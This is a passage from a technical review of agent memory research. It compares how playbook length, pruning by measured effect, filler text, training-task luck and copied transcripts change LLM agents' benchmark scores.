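| ACE after 20 steps | about 1,500 | 65% |
| MCE, short version | about 1,500 | 73% |
| ACE after one pass | 12,000 | 71% |
| MCE, long version | 20,000 | 75% |
| ACE after two passes | 23,000 | 69% |
| ACE, final version | 79,000 | 70% |

ACE and GEPA scored almost the same at similar lengths. ACE then gained 6 points as its playbook grew to 12,000 tokens, but nothing more as it grew to 79,000. The short MCE text outscored every ACE playbook, including one about 50 times as long. All the FiNER scores are whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 questions. With that many questions, the 8-point difference between the short MCE text and the ACE playbook of the same length has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the ranking of individual versions is uncertain. Still,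 the lack of improvement from 12,000 to 79,000 tokens is hard to reconcile with the view that more detail is better.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same when they limited the length of ACE's playbook on FiNER. The agent scored 78.6 with a limit of 10,000 tokens, 78.4 with 50,000 and 78.3 with 100,000. They don't report whether the playbook ever reached the higher limits, but in the experiment by Ye and colleagues it had exceeded 10,000 tokens after a single pass. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a sign that ACE doesn't need careful tuning, but it also means that allowing longer playbooks didn't improve performance on this task.

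Longer texts may still help on other tasks. MCE's best memory for the chemistry test had 86,000 tokens and scored 20%, compared with 15% for GEPA. For criminal charges, MCE's best memory had 44,000 tokens but scored 0.70, almost the same as GEPA's 0.69. Chemistry may involve more separate facts that the model doesn't already know.

Specific detail may matter even where total length doesn't. *Combee* (2026) tested ACE when it merged lessons from many attempts at once. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 70% to 87% with batches of 10, but only to 74% with batches of 100. In a separate test on FiNER, a model graded the playbooks as much less specific when ACE had merged lessons in batches of 125. Letting a playbook grow without removing anything can even lower performance. In one AppWorld setting in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, the agent scored 46.6 with the whole playbook after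 up to ten passes and 78.4 with no playbook.

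## How much of a playbook's gain survives when most of it is cut?

When an ACE playbook clearly helps, the agent can usually keep most of the gain with 40% of the text or less, provided the right lessons remain. Pham and colleagues tested this by removing lessons from finished playbooks, which isolates the effect of size better than comparing texts from different methods. Thirteen of their playbooks raised success by more than 5 points, and the cut versions kept about 95% of the combined gain. The same procedure also produced 14 playbooks that lowered success by more than 5 points, and cutting those mostly undid the damage.

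### Measuring which lessons help

An agent can see whether it succeeded while following a lesson, but it can't see what would have happened without that lesson. The method of Pham and colleagues, Randomized Block Curation, makes this comparison by experiment:

1. The software groups the lessons into eight blocks by the similarity of their embeddings. A single lesson rarely changes success enough to measure in a few hundred episodes, but a block of related lessons may.
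2. The agent attempts practice tasks that played no part in writing the playbook. Before each episode, the software in effect flips a fair coin for every block to decide whether it goes into the prompt. One round has 684 episodes on AppWorld and 600 on WebShop or ALFWorld.
3. A regression estimates how much each block raises or lowers success.
4. The software drops every block without a positive estimate. It then adds lessons from the remaining blocks, best block first, up to 40% of the playbook's original tokens.

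Let $y$ be the agent's success in an episode and let $z_j$ be 1 if block $j$ is in the prompt and 0 if not. $V(T)$ is the mean success when the agent reads the set of blocks $T$. Pham and colleagues define the effect of block $j$ as its average gain over all combinations of the other blocks:

$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}_T\left[V(T \cup \{j\}) - V(T)\right]$$

The coin for block $j$ has no connection with the task or with the other coins. Episodes with and without the block therefore have the same expected mix of tasks and of other lessons, and the block itself is the only systematic difference between them. With $m$ blocks, this gives

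$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 0] = \frac{1}{2^{m-1}} \sum_T \left[V(T \cup \{j\}) - V(T)\right] = \theta_j$$

For eight blocks, the sum covers the 128 equally likely combinations of the other seven. The simple difference in success between the two groups of episodes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the effect, even if the blocks influence one another.

Every episode provides information about all eight blocks, so removing one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many episodes to reach the same precision. The variance of each estimate is about $4\sigma^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of episodes and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of success on a given task. For a task that the agent either passes or fails, $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, so 600 episodes give a standard error of up to 4 points. The method can reliably detect a block that lowers the success rate by 10 points,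 but not one that raises it by 2.

In practice, the software estimates all the effects together by minimizing

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - \alpha_{x_i} - z_i^\top \theta\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $\alpha_{x_i}$ is a separate baseline for each task, which keeps differences in task difficulty from adding noise. The last term shrinks all the estimates towards zero by roughly the same factor. This largely preserves their signs and order, which are all the method uses.

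An average effect can still be a poor guide to which blocks to keep together. Suppose two blocks contain the same useful advice and either one alone adds 10 points. Each block's estimated effect is 5 points, because it adds 10 when the other is absent and nothing when the other is present. The method would keep both if they fit, although the second uses tokens without improving performance.

### Retained shares

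Pham and colleagues tested ACE with three open models: Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B. On AppWorld, they grew one set of playbooks with pass/fail feedback, where the model learned only whether an attempt had passed, and another with per-test feedback, where it saw the result of each check on its work. They grew three playbooks for each of 11 combinations of model, benchmark and feedback, or "settings". The table shows the 13 of these 33 playbooks that gained more than 5 points. The retained shares are calculated from the published scores.

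| Model, benchmark and growth run | No playbook | Whole | Cut to 40% or less | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, ALFWorld, 1 | 74.9 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 90% |
| Qwen 27B, ALFWorld, 2 | 74.9 | 93.8 | 84.6 | 51% |
| Gemma, ALFWorld, 1 | 50.6 | 84.3 | 83.1 | 96% |
| Gemma, ALFWorld, 2 | 50.6 | 88.8 | 82.1 | 82% |
| Gemma, ALFWorld, 3 | 50.6 | 79.9 | 78.4 | 95% |
| Qwen 27B, WebShop, 1 | 44.4 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 127% |
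| Qwen 27B, WebShop, 2 | 44.4 | 58.9 | 54.7 | 71% |
| Qwen 27B, WebShop, 3 | 44.4 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 101% |
| Gemma, WebShop, 1 | 47.7 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 112% |
| Gemma, WebShop, 2 | 47.7 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 106% |
| Gemma, WebShop, 3 | 47.7 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 123% |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, pass/fail, 2 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 101% |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, per-test, 1 | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.0 | 118% |

The whole playbooks added 19.9 points on average and the cut ones added 18.8. In 7 of the 13 cases, the cut version scored at least as well as the whole one. The share of its gain that each playbook kept is imprecise, because some gains are only about 10 points, not far above the noise. Still, some playbooks do lose a large part of their value. Qwen's second ALFWorld playbook kept 51% of its gain, and the drop of 9.2 points probably isn't just noise.

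Pham and colleagues don't give the token counts of whole playbooks, but the nine most clearly harmful blocks, which they list, have 769 to 2,276 tokens each. If the other blocks in the same playbooks are about as long, the whole playbooks have roughly 7,000 to 14,000 tokens and the cut ones at most 3,000 to 6,000. A few thousand tokens therefore seem to be enough for most of the gain from these playbooks. All nine blocks come from AppWorld and WebShop, so the ALFWorld playbooks may be longer or shorter.

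### Which lessons to keep

The same paper compares several ways of choosing the lessons for a cut playbook. One ranks them by how often the model tagged them as helpful. Another retrieves those most similar to the task, and a third picks lessons at random. All have the same limit of 40% of the tokens. These are average scores over three growth runs, for the four settings in which the whole playbook gained more than 5 points on average:

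| Setting | No playbook | Whole | Measured effect | Helpful tags | Similarity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 80.5 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 50.6 | 84.3 | 81.2 | 85.1 | 83.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 27B, WebShop | 44.4 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 58.4 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Gemma, WebShop | 47.7 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 48.1 | 47.4 |

On ALFWorld, a random cut kept about 91% of Gemma's gain but only 38% of Qwen's. Gemma's lessons may overlap so much that almost any selection covers the main points, or Gemma may need only basic instructions about the game, while Qwen already solves three-quarters of the tasks without help. On WebShop, random cuts kept 25% of Qwen's gain and none of Gemma's. So even when a playbook contains a lot of unnecessary text, it can matter which parts are cut.

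Across the four settings, choosing lessons by the model's own "helpful" tags kept 98% of the gain, and choosing them by effects measured over several hundred practice episodes kept 92%. The tags therefore worked as well as the measurements, as long as the playbook was good to begin with. Choosing by similarity kept 61%, with nearly all of the loss on WebShop. This may be because WebShop tasks mostly describe a product, while the useful lessons are about how to search and when to buy, so the two share little wording.

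The advantage of cutting by measured effect comes from the other seven settings. Across all 11, playbooks cut this way averaged 61.9, while those cut by tags averaged 50.9, below the 54.4 with no playbook.

### Playbooks that do harm

With whole playbooks, the average score over the 11 settings was 51.2, also lower than without a playbook. The worst results were for Qwen 27B on AppWorld with pass/fail feedback, where the agent scored 78.4 without a playbook and 31.2, 17.7 and 8.7 with the three it had written. With per-test feedback, it scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with its three playbooks. Within each set of three, only the order of the training tasks and the randomness in the model's output differed.

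Much of the damage on AppWorld came from rules that told the agent to always give an answer. The agent ends each task by calling complete_task, which can take an answer. Many tasks, such as sending a payment, don't ask for one, and the agent fails if it gives one anyway. Under pass/fail feedback, Qwen 27B wrote that it should "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument". The block containing this rule has 14 lessons and 1,237 tokens. With the block in the prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that expected none, compared with 37.5% without it. The block lowered success by an estimated 31.8 points.

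The model had tagged that rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Every episode ends with a call to complete_task, so the rule seemed relevant in all of them, and the model couldn't see which check had failed. With per-test feedback, it saw the failed checks and wrote no such rule, though a playbook could still be harmful, as the score of 30.0 shows.

The harmful rules for Qwen 9B on WebShop instead told the agent to check a product again or give up on it if a requirement wasn't confirmed. With the worst of these blocks in the prompt, the agent bought something in 27.0% of episodes, down from 38.5%. The model had given this block 586 harmful tags and only 133 helpful ones, but ACE never deletes a lesson, so the agent kept reading it. Across 81 blocks from ten settings, the rank correlation between helpful tags and measured effect was only 0.21, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

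Cutting the 14 harmful playbooks by measured effect made most of them harmless but not useful. On average, the agent scored 26 points lower with the full playbooks than with no playbook, and about 1 point lower with the cut versions. It still scored more than 5 points lower with three of the cut versions, and more than 5 points higher with only one. In the first pass/fail run with Qwen 27B, the software kept 8% of the text, perhaps 1,100 tokens. The agent then scored 81.0, too close to the 78.4 it scored without a playbook to count as a clear gain.

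The full method also chooses among growth runs. It cuts three playbooks, scores the three cut versions, the three whole ones and no playbook on fresh practice episodes, then uses whichever scores highest. This raised the ACE average to 67.2. Choosing only between the best whole playbook and none reached 66.1, so most of the improvement did not require cutting. Because the full method often chose a whole playbook, it used 60% of the whole playbook's tokens on average, and 67.2 is therefore not the score of a playbook cut to 40% of its tokens.

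The method requires practice tasks with a reliable measure of success. When Pham and colleagues replaced the measured outcomes on AppWorld with a model's judgement of whether the agent had succeeded, the method failed for both Qwen models under pass/fail feedback. It also requires extra episodes. For a single growth run, measuring the blocks used about 94 million tokens, in addition to the 227 million used to write the playbook. The agent then used 97,000 fewer tokens per task than with the whole playbook, so the savings would offset the tokens spent on measurement after about 1,000 tasks.

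These playbooks may be worse than ACE's usual ones because the model wrote lessons from batches of 16 or 32 tasks at a time. In *Combee*'s batch experiment, accuracy fell from 87% to 80.5% when the batch size rose from 10 to 20. But batch size can't be the whole explanation, since good and bad playbooks came from batches of the same size.

Systems that write separate notes can also be unstable. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank with GPT-5-mini on three sets of web tasks, running each experiment three times. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more from run to run with the memory than without it, though three runs give only a rough estimate of variation. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, for example, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

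The order of the tasks mattered more. WebArena usually starts with easy tasks. The agent without memory passes about 75% of these, but its success rate later falls below 40%. In this order, ReasoningBank added 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. When Ye, Li and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Some of its notes recommended calling an API, although the agent could use only a browser. Like the rule about complete_task, this advice was sensible but based on a wrong guess about the environment. Giving the note-writing model more information about the environment and the grading recovered 31% of the drop.

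### Smaller budgets, longer playbooks and cheatsheets

Pham and colleagues chose the 40% limit after a test on four settings. Their method scored 46.1 with a 20% limit, 47.4 with 40% and 46.1 with 60%, compared with 31.3 without a playbook. The 20% version, at perhaps 1,400 to 2,800 tokens, therefore kept about 92% of the 40% version's gain. Much of the gain at every size comes from choosing among three growth runs, and the 1.3-point differences are too small to show which limit is best.

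Keeping more of the blocks estimated to help didn't improve the results. In the first growth run of each setting, the cut playbooks averaged 65.2 with the 40% limit and 63.8 when they kept every block with a positive estimate. Gemma on ALFWorld scored 83.1 with at most 40% of its playbook, 75.9 with 67% and 84.3 with all of it. Separate practice and evaluation estimates of the blocks agreed in this setting, so Pham and colleagues attribute the drop at 67% to small benefits that don't add together when the agent reads the blocks together.

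Combining lessons from different playbooks also worked poorly. When the researchers pooled the lessons from three growth runs and cut the pool to the usual size, the average on the four development settings was 41.1, below the 45.2 from choosing the best whole playbook or none. Some lessons may depend on others from the same run.

Cutting matters more as playbooks grow. ACE has a setting for maximum length, but *RIZZ* (2026) reports that it is only an instruction in the prompt, which the model does not follow. One playbook with a limit of 80,000 tokens had passed 130,000 after 290 steps. Much of the added text may be repetition. *SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes skill files that keep getting longer after the agent has largely stopped adding new procedures. A rule such as "never overwrite the source file" may appear in the introduction, in three branches of the procedure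 and again in an example. *SkillZip* proposes stating each rule once and keeping the rare exceptions, which shortens the file without losing any requirement.

Pham and colleagues also tested playbooks after up to ten passes through the training tasks. On AppWorld with per-test feedback, Qwen 27B scored 78.4 with no playbook, 46.6 with the whole one and 84.9 with one cut to 31% of the average length. Qwen 9B scored 19.8 with no playbook, 17.7 with the whole one and 32.3 with one cut to 34%. In three of the nine settings, including both on ALFWorld, a whole playbook did better in practice episodes, so growing a playbook for longer didn't always leave useless text in it.

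The results were weaker for Dynamic Cheatsheet. Over eight settings, the agent averaged 53.8 with no memory, 61.3 with the whole cheatsheet and 61.1 with one cut to 35% of the tokens on average. The cut version therefore kept 97% of the gain, but this is partly because the whole cheatsheet helped little or not at all in some settings, and cutting it there raised the score. In the four settings where the whole cheatsheet added more than 5 points, the cut version kept 84% of the gain, and only 61% for Qwen 27B on WebShop. Choosing entries by how often the model had used them kept 53% in those four settings. A rewritten document may spread related information over several entries, so removing one could weaken the others. The full method used a whole cheatsheet in seven of the eight settings and scored 66.5, about the same as only choosing among whole cheatsheets.

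### Fewer past cases in customer service

A similar pattern holds when the agent reads whole past cases. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCOMPOSER*, stored transcripts of customer-service tasks from TAU2-Bench, each with a review that the model wrote afterwards. One case with its review has 2,300 to 3,000 tokens on average, so even a single case is as long as many distilled memories. They varied how many of the most similar cases the agent read. The scores are average success rates over retail, airline and telecom tasks:

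| Past cases in the prompt | Qwen3 4B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 39.6% | 48.7% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 56.9% |
| 5 | 43.1% | 55.2% |
| 7 | 44.4% | 55.4% |

One case gave both models about half the gain that seven cases did. Three cases gave Qwen 83% of the seven-case gain and gave Ministral slightly more than seven did.

Xie and colleagues then trained a model, MemComposer, to read short versions of ten candidate cases and choose which ones to give the agent, and in what order. On retail tasks, Qwen scored 45.6% without any cases, 57.5% with all ten (24,300 tokens), and 60.0% with MemComposer's selection (9,200 tokens on average). The shorter memory retained 121% of the gain with 38% of the tokens. The 2.5-point difference is four of 160 attempts, so the two scores are best treated as equal.

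Good selection was essential, because no other method scored above 51.2% with 9,200 tokens or fewer. Order also mattered. Rearranging the selected cases by four simple rules, such as similarity or length, lowered Ministral's success by 6.1 points on average. MemComposer first has to read ten summaries of 1,000 to 1,400 tokens each, which reduces the token saving. But it reads them only once per task, while the selected cases stay in the agent's prompt throughout the conversation.

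Some of the benefit probably comes from cases that nearly contain the answer. Training and test tasks in TAU2-Bench can involve the same customer and order. In one example, the agent failed all four attempts to exchange a laptop, then succeeded in all four after reading a past case in which the same customer made the same exchange. That case included the exact command, with the order and item numbers. An agent serving new customers couldn't count on such a match.

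### Recalling past events

Short memories lose more when the agent has to remember particular events. In *Compact-Memory LLM Agents via Online Max-Member Clustering and Atom-Aware Packing*, Geng, Wang and Yuan (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,496 questions about 208 long episodes. Their system groups related pieces of the record and puts the most relevant groups into the prompt. The model scored 0.311 with about 4,000 tokens selected this way and 0.373 with the full record of 12,500. Geng and colleagues describe this as 83% of the quality with 32% of the tokens. But the model scored 0.169 with no record, so the system kept 70% of the full record's gain. In separate runs, the system scored 0.279 with about 2,600 tokens, 0.316 with 4,000 and 0.360 with 5,000, so accuracy was still rising at the largest size.

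*FlexA-Mem* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of recall with ongoing tasks. Its system stores the full history and gives the model a timeline of short records plus whatever original text fits. On AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software issues to fix), the history is the agent's earlier steps in the same task. On LongMemEval and LoCoMo, it is past conversations that the model has to answer questions about. All scores are percentages for GPT-5.4 mini, and the limits apply to the whole prompt.

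| Test | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | – | 64.3 | 78.0 | – | – | – | 78.6 |
| AppWorld, challenge | – | 40.3 | 62.4 | – | – | – | 62.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | – | – | 66.5 | – | – | 67.9 |
| LongMemEval | – | 78.0 | – | 81.6 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 88.4 |
| LoCoMo | 69.9 | 73.2 | – | 78.1 | – | – | 83.4 |

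On AppWorld, 6,000 tokens were enough to match the full history. That isn't an extreme cut, since the longest prompt in a typical normal task had 10,400 tokens. On LongMemEval, where histories average 103,000 tokens, the system scored 2.7 points below the full history with 32,000 tokens. A-Mem, an older system that retrieves whole notes, matched the full history with the same number of tokens, scoring 88.6%.

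Customer service agents also seem to need little of the conversation so far. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 79.3% of TAU2-Bench tasks with its full context and 78.8% when the software kept condensing the context to fit within 8,000 tokens.

The timeline explains much of the difference in results between acting and recalling. On 147 AppWorld tasks not used in the design, Xu and colleagues gave the agent only the timeline and its most recent steps. It completed 76.2% of the tasks within 4,000 tokens, almost the same as the 77.6% it completed with the full history. The short records were enough for it to know that it had already logged in or read an app's instructions. On LongMemEval, the timeline alone reached just 41.4% at that size, because a summary often leaves out the exact date or name needed to answer a question.

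For such questions, simple copying worked as well as anything a model wrote. A keyword search that put matching passages into the prompt unchanged scored 78.4% on LongMemEval with 4,000 tokens, and needed no model calls to prepare the memory. *MemFail* (2026) found that accuracy generally rose with token use when the main problem was detail lost in summaries, but could fall when it was finding the right entry, because long entries are harder to search accurately.

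## Is it the content that helps, or only extra text, luck or computation?

The content of a memory matters in some experiments, where generic advice of the same length did not reproduce a real playbook's effect. In others, irrelevant text helped more than the memories did, or copied transcripts worked as well as distilled notes. Suzgun and colleagues compared Dynamic Cheatsheet with an empty-memory control. That comparison can't show whether other text as long as the notes would have worked, whether the agent was lucky in its training tasks, or whether the extra computation would have helped without the notes.

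### Generic advice of the same length

In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested playbooks on models and tasks other than the ones they came from. They ran an agent repeatedly on training tasks and kept the tasks it failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 then turned the attempts at these tasks into a fixed playbook of 292 to 698 words, or roughly 400 to 900 tokens.

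For three combinations of playbook, model and task type on TAU2-Bench, they also ran a filler control. Opus rewrote each playbook as generic workflow advice, with the same number of sections, about the same length and the same checklist style. The rewritten version had no tool names, no procedures specific to the field and no rules about the order of actions. Scores are in percent:

| Playbook and test | No playbook | Generic advice | Real playbook |
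|---|---|---|---|
| Retail playbook, 14B model, retail tasks | 55.2 | 57.1 | 62.6 |
| Telecom playbook, 7B model, airline tasks | 15.6 | 14.4 | 8.7 |
| Airline playbook, 32B model, retail tasks | 72.4 | 70.7 | 60.8 |

If $F$ is the filler text, the gain from a memory $S$ splits into two parts:

$$V(S) - V(\varnothing) = [V(F) - V(\varnothing)] + [V(S) - V(F)]$$

In the first row, 1.9 of the 7.4 points gained came from having a checklist of that length and 5.5 came from its content. In the other two rows, the generic advice lowered the agent's score by less than 2 points, while the real playbook lowered it by 6.9 and 11.6 points.

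The harm is also evidence that agents act on the content. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight. With the telecom playbook, the agent often sent a compensation certificate that the task did not call for, and its success rate fell from 62% to 12%.

However, Lin and colleagues chose these three combinations because the playbooks had large effects there. Large measured effects are usually partly due to luck, which a separate run with generic advice would not share. The table therefore probably exaggerates the difference between real and generic playbooks.

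A broader comparison in the same study avoids this problem. It put each of nine playbooks, unchanged, into the prompt for its own field and for two other fields, so length and format were identical. Playbooks did better in their own field by an average of 1.72 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 2.97). That advantage is small, but it reflects only the content specific to one field. It leaves out the benefit of rules that could help in all three, such as confirming a change with the customer.

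*VibeMemBench* (2026) gave three coding models irrelevant filler in place of lessons from earlier work: a few sentences about a cat on a sofa and a woman who cooks dumplings. Over 111 tasks with four attempts each, their success rates fell by 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points, all within the noise. The filler was not matched in length to the real memory, so this shows only that having some text in the memory's place doesn't help.

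Lin and colleagues also compared a playbook with worked examples of similar size on ALFWorld. GPT-5.4 wrote the playbook (4,191 bytes) from a small Qwen model's attempts, and the examples were five of that model's successful attempts (4,001 bytes). A larger model, Qwen3-32B, solved 107 of 148 games (72.3%) with the playbook and 91 (61.5%) with the examples. The 10.8-point difference has a confidence interval of 2.7 to 18.9, so it is unlikely to be chance. The examples evidently helped too, since the same model solved about half the games or slightly fewer in other runs with no playbook.

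This is good evidence that distilled text can hold more useful information per byte than transcripts. But some of that information may have come from GPT-5.4, which is much stronger than the model that played the training games. The same doubt applies to ExpeL, whose rules helped less when a weaker model wrote them.

### One clear gain among 135 tests

Lin and colleagues measured 135 combinations of playbook, model and task type on TAU2-Bench. At the usual 5% threshold, about seven would look significant even if no playbook had any effect, so the researchers applied the Holm correction. This method ranks the results by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/135, or about 0.0004, the next below 0.05/134, and so on until one fails.

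Only one result passed the full test: a playbook from a 14B model's telecom tasks raised a 7B model's success rate on telecom by 9.7 points. Two drops of more than 9 points each passed only a weaker version, which corrected for fewer comparisons at a time.

Some of the other 134 effects may still be real. The confidence interval for a single combination was often 10 points wide or more, so a real gain of 3 or 4 points would usually go undetected. These results also show that someone who tried many combinations and reported only the best one could present a gain of almost 10 points, even though the same set of results included losses of about the same size.

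### Luck in the training tasks

Testing an agent on many tasks reduces luck in the final score, but not luck in what the agent experienced while writing its memory. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, measured the second kind of luck directly. In their experiment, GPT-4o-mini drives a car in a simple highway simulator, choosing an action every second, such as slowing down or keeping its speed. The main task is to merge with other traffic without colliding.

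The agent builds its memory over eight practice episodes, and the memory then stays fixed for 100 test episodes. Jia and Li compared two retrieval memories. One is their version of DiLu, an earlier driving agent that looks up written descriptions of similar scenes. The other is their own design, TG-Mem, which stores each scene as a graph of how the vehicles move over several seconds.

With the first set of practice episodes, the agent avoided collisions in 67% of tests with the DiLu version and 66% with TG-Mem, compared with 51% without a memory. Jia and Li then repeated the experiment with nine more sets of eight episodes. The scores ranged from 11% to 37% for the DiLu version and from 8% to 48% for TG-Mem. Each memory thus beat no memory in only one set out of ten, and on average each lowered the score by about 20 points. If a memory were equally likely to help or harm, the probability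 of one success or fewer in ten would be

$$\frac{\binom{10}{0} + \binom{10}{1}}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 0.011$$

A paper based on the first set alone would have reported a gain of 15 or 16 points. Pham and colleagues found similar swings even when the training tasks stayed the same.

Jia and Li also gave the agent irrelevant text, matched to TG-Mem's total of about 1,040 tokens per decision. The second column of scores below counts an episode as a success only if the car also finished in time and kept up at least 90% of the no-memory agent's average speed. The memory rows are for the first practice set.

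| Text in the prompt | No collision | No collision, good progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 40% |
| DiLu version | 67% | 67% |
| TG-Mem | 66% | 45% |
| Irrelevant filler | 80% | 29% |

The filler scored higher than both memories on the first measure. Three other fillers scored between 59% and 73%, about the same as the memories. By the formula above, the DiLu version's 16-point gain is the sum of 29 points from extra text and −13 points from its content.

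Filler probably helped by making the model brake earlier, which nearly always prevents a collision on this task. A 15-token instruction to drive defensively raised the score to 98%, and a script that always slowed down, with no language model, also scored 98%. The collision score therefore mainly measured the agent's caution, which almost any change to the prompt could affect.

The DiLu version did have a much better progress score than the filler, but that result comes from the best of its ten practice sets. An episode with a collision can't count as good progress, so on the other nine sets the DiLu version can have scored at most 37%, below the 40% scored without a memory.

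A rulebook of up to eight rules, written once from the practice episodes and included in every prompt, is the closest thing in the study to a distilled memory. It scored 97% or 98% on each of the first five practice sets, but 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23% on five new ones, so the first five results were not enough to show that the method was reliable. The best rulebooks amounted to an instruction to slow down all the time, and they scored zero when progress was counted.

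These numbers should not be generalized to other agents, because they come from one small model, released in 2024, in one simplified simulator. Llama-3.3-70B avoided collisions in at least 90% of episodes under every condition, so a memory could add little. Eight practice episodes are also very few. With 40, the DiLu version scored 54% and 60% on two sets where it had scored 67% and 28% with eight, so the scores became more stable but not clearly better than without a memory.

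The effect also depended on how often the agent acted. In small trials of 20 episodes each, the DiLu version raised the agent's score by 40 points when it acted every two seconds and by 16 when it acted every second, but lowered its score by 30 when it acted three times a second. The method still carries over to other studies, since any study that grows a single memory could have the same problem without its authors knowing.

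### Copying past transcripts

Distilling takes work, so it should help the agent more than showing it its old transcripts. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six agent benchmarks with the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The baseline was plain retrieval, which finds the two past tasks whose descriptions are most similar to the current task's and copies their transcripts into the prompt.

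They compared it with four memory systems. Memp writes step-by-step workflows, and ReasoningBank writes strategy notes. G-Memory combines general insights with condensed transcripts. SkillPro keeps a pool of skills, and the agent picks one at each step. All of them learned from training tasks and stayed fixed during the test. Scores are in percent, or out of 100 for WebShop.

| Memory | ALFWorld | WebShop | Mind2Web | BigCodeBench (Python) | AppWorld | TAU2-Bench | Average |
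|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 16.9 | 12.5 | 61.0 | 39.5 |
| Two transcripts | 73.1 | 38.4 | 45.3 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 69.0 | 45.0 |
| Memp | 76.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 20.3 | 14.3 | 62.0 | 44.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 62.7 | 34.3 | 49.9 | 14.9 | 14.3 | 51.0 | 37.9 |
| G-Memory | 73.9 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 | 22.6 | 78.0 | 46.9 |
| SkillPro | 47.0 | 42.5 | 43.6 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 55.0 | 35.1 |

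The memory systems beat plain retrieval in 9 of 24 comparisons and tied in one. They beat the agent without memory in only 11. G-Memory has the best average, but it gives the agent condensed transcripts as well as distilled notes, so its lead doesn't show that the notes alone help. Its 9-point lead over plain retrieval on TAU2-Bench was measured on 100 tasks and has a standard error of about 6 points.

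Distilled text did relatively well on the two web benchmarks, where He and colleagues think workflows and strategies are easier to use than long traces. Even there, the agent usually did better with no memory. On AppWorld, copied transcripts raised the score by 10 points, while workflows or strategy notes raised it by less than 2. An AppWorld transcript contains working calls to the apps, and a small model may copy those more easily than it can reconstruct them from a summary.

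### Extra attempts

Memory also uses tokens that the agent could use for something else. On ALFWorld, the agent in the same study used about 76,000 tokens per task with no memory and 238,000 with Memp, including a share of the tokens used to build the memory. For the same number of tokens, the agent without memory could have tried each task three times. The study by He and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

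Other results suggest that extra attempts can replace part of a memory's benefit. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tests agents on long AI research tasks, with three runs each. Experience from other tasks raised a GPT agent's average score across the three runs by 0.063, but its best score by only 0.022. For a GLM agent, however, the best score rose more than the average.

Lin and colleagues saw a pattern like the GPT agent's on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of web research questions. When the context window was the same size as in training, a playbook raised success on a single attempt by 4 to 8 points, but not the share of questions the agent got right at least once in three attempts. The playbook seems to have made the agent more reliable on questions it could already answer sometimes. That is still useful, because a user with three different answers often can't tell which is right.

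In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) test whether extra computation could explain the high scores of their memory system, BEAM. BEAM writes short notes about past tasks and trains a small model to predict which notes will help with a new task. It also produces three answers and has a judge model choose one. To equalize computation, the researchers had three other memory systems each produce three answers and use the same judge.

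All three competitors still scored below BEAM on GPQA-Diamond and on the philosophy questions of MMLU-Pro. Choosing one of BEAM's three answers at random scored about as well as the best competitor did with the judge. Extra answers therefore don't explain BEAM's lead over other memories. But the control did not include a plain model with three answers, so it's unclear how much of BEAM's average gain of 5 to 6 points over no memory comes from sampling. BEAM also reruns past tasks with one note left out at a time to train its predictor, and the competitors didn't get that extra computation.

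### One component at a time

Two memory systems usually differ in several ways at once. Wang (2026), in *MemDelta*, changed single components and kept the rest fixed. The test was the 500 questions of LongMemEval-S, which measure recall of past conversations, not skill at tasks. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| What the model reads besides the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2% |
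| Random passages, about 5,000 tokens | 3.2% |
| Retrieved passages, MiniLM embeddings | 47.2% |
| Retrieved passages, OpenAI embeddings | 53.4% |
| Full history | 49.8% |

Random passages added 1 point and relevant ones added at least 45, so extra text alone accounts for almost none of the gain here. This is to be expected, since urging caution or offering encouragement doesn't help a model guess the name of a user's playlist.

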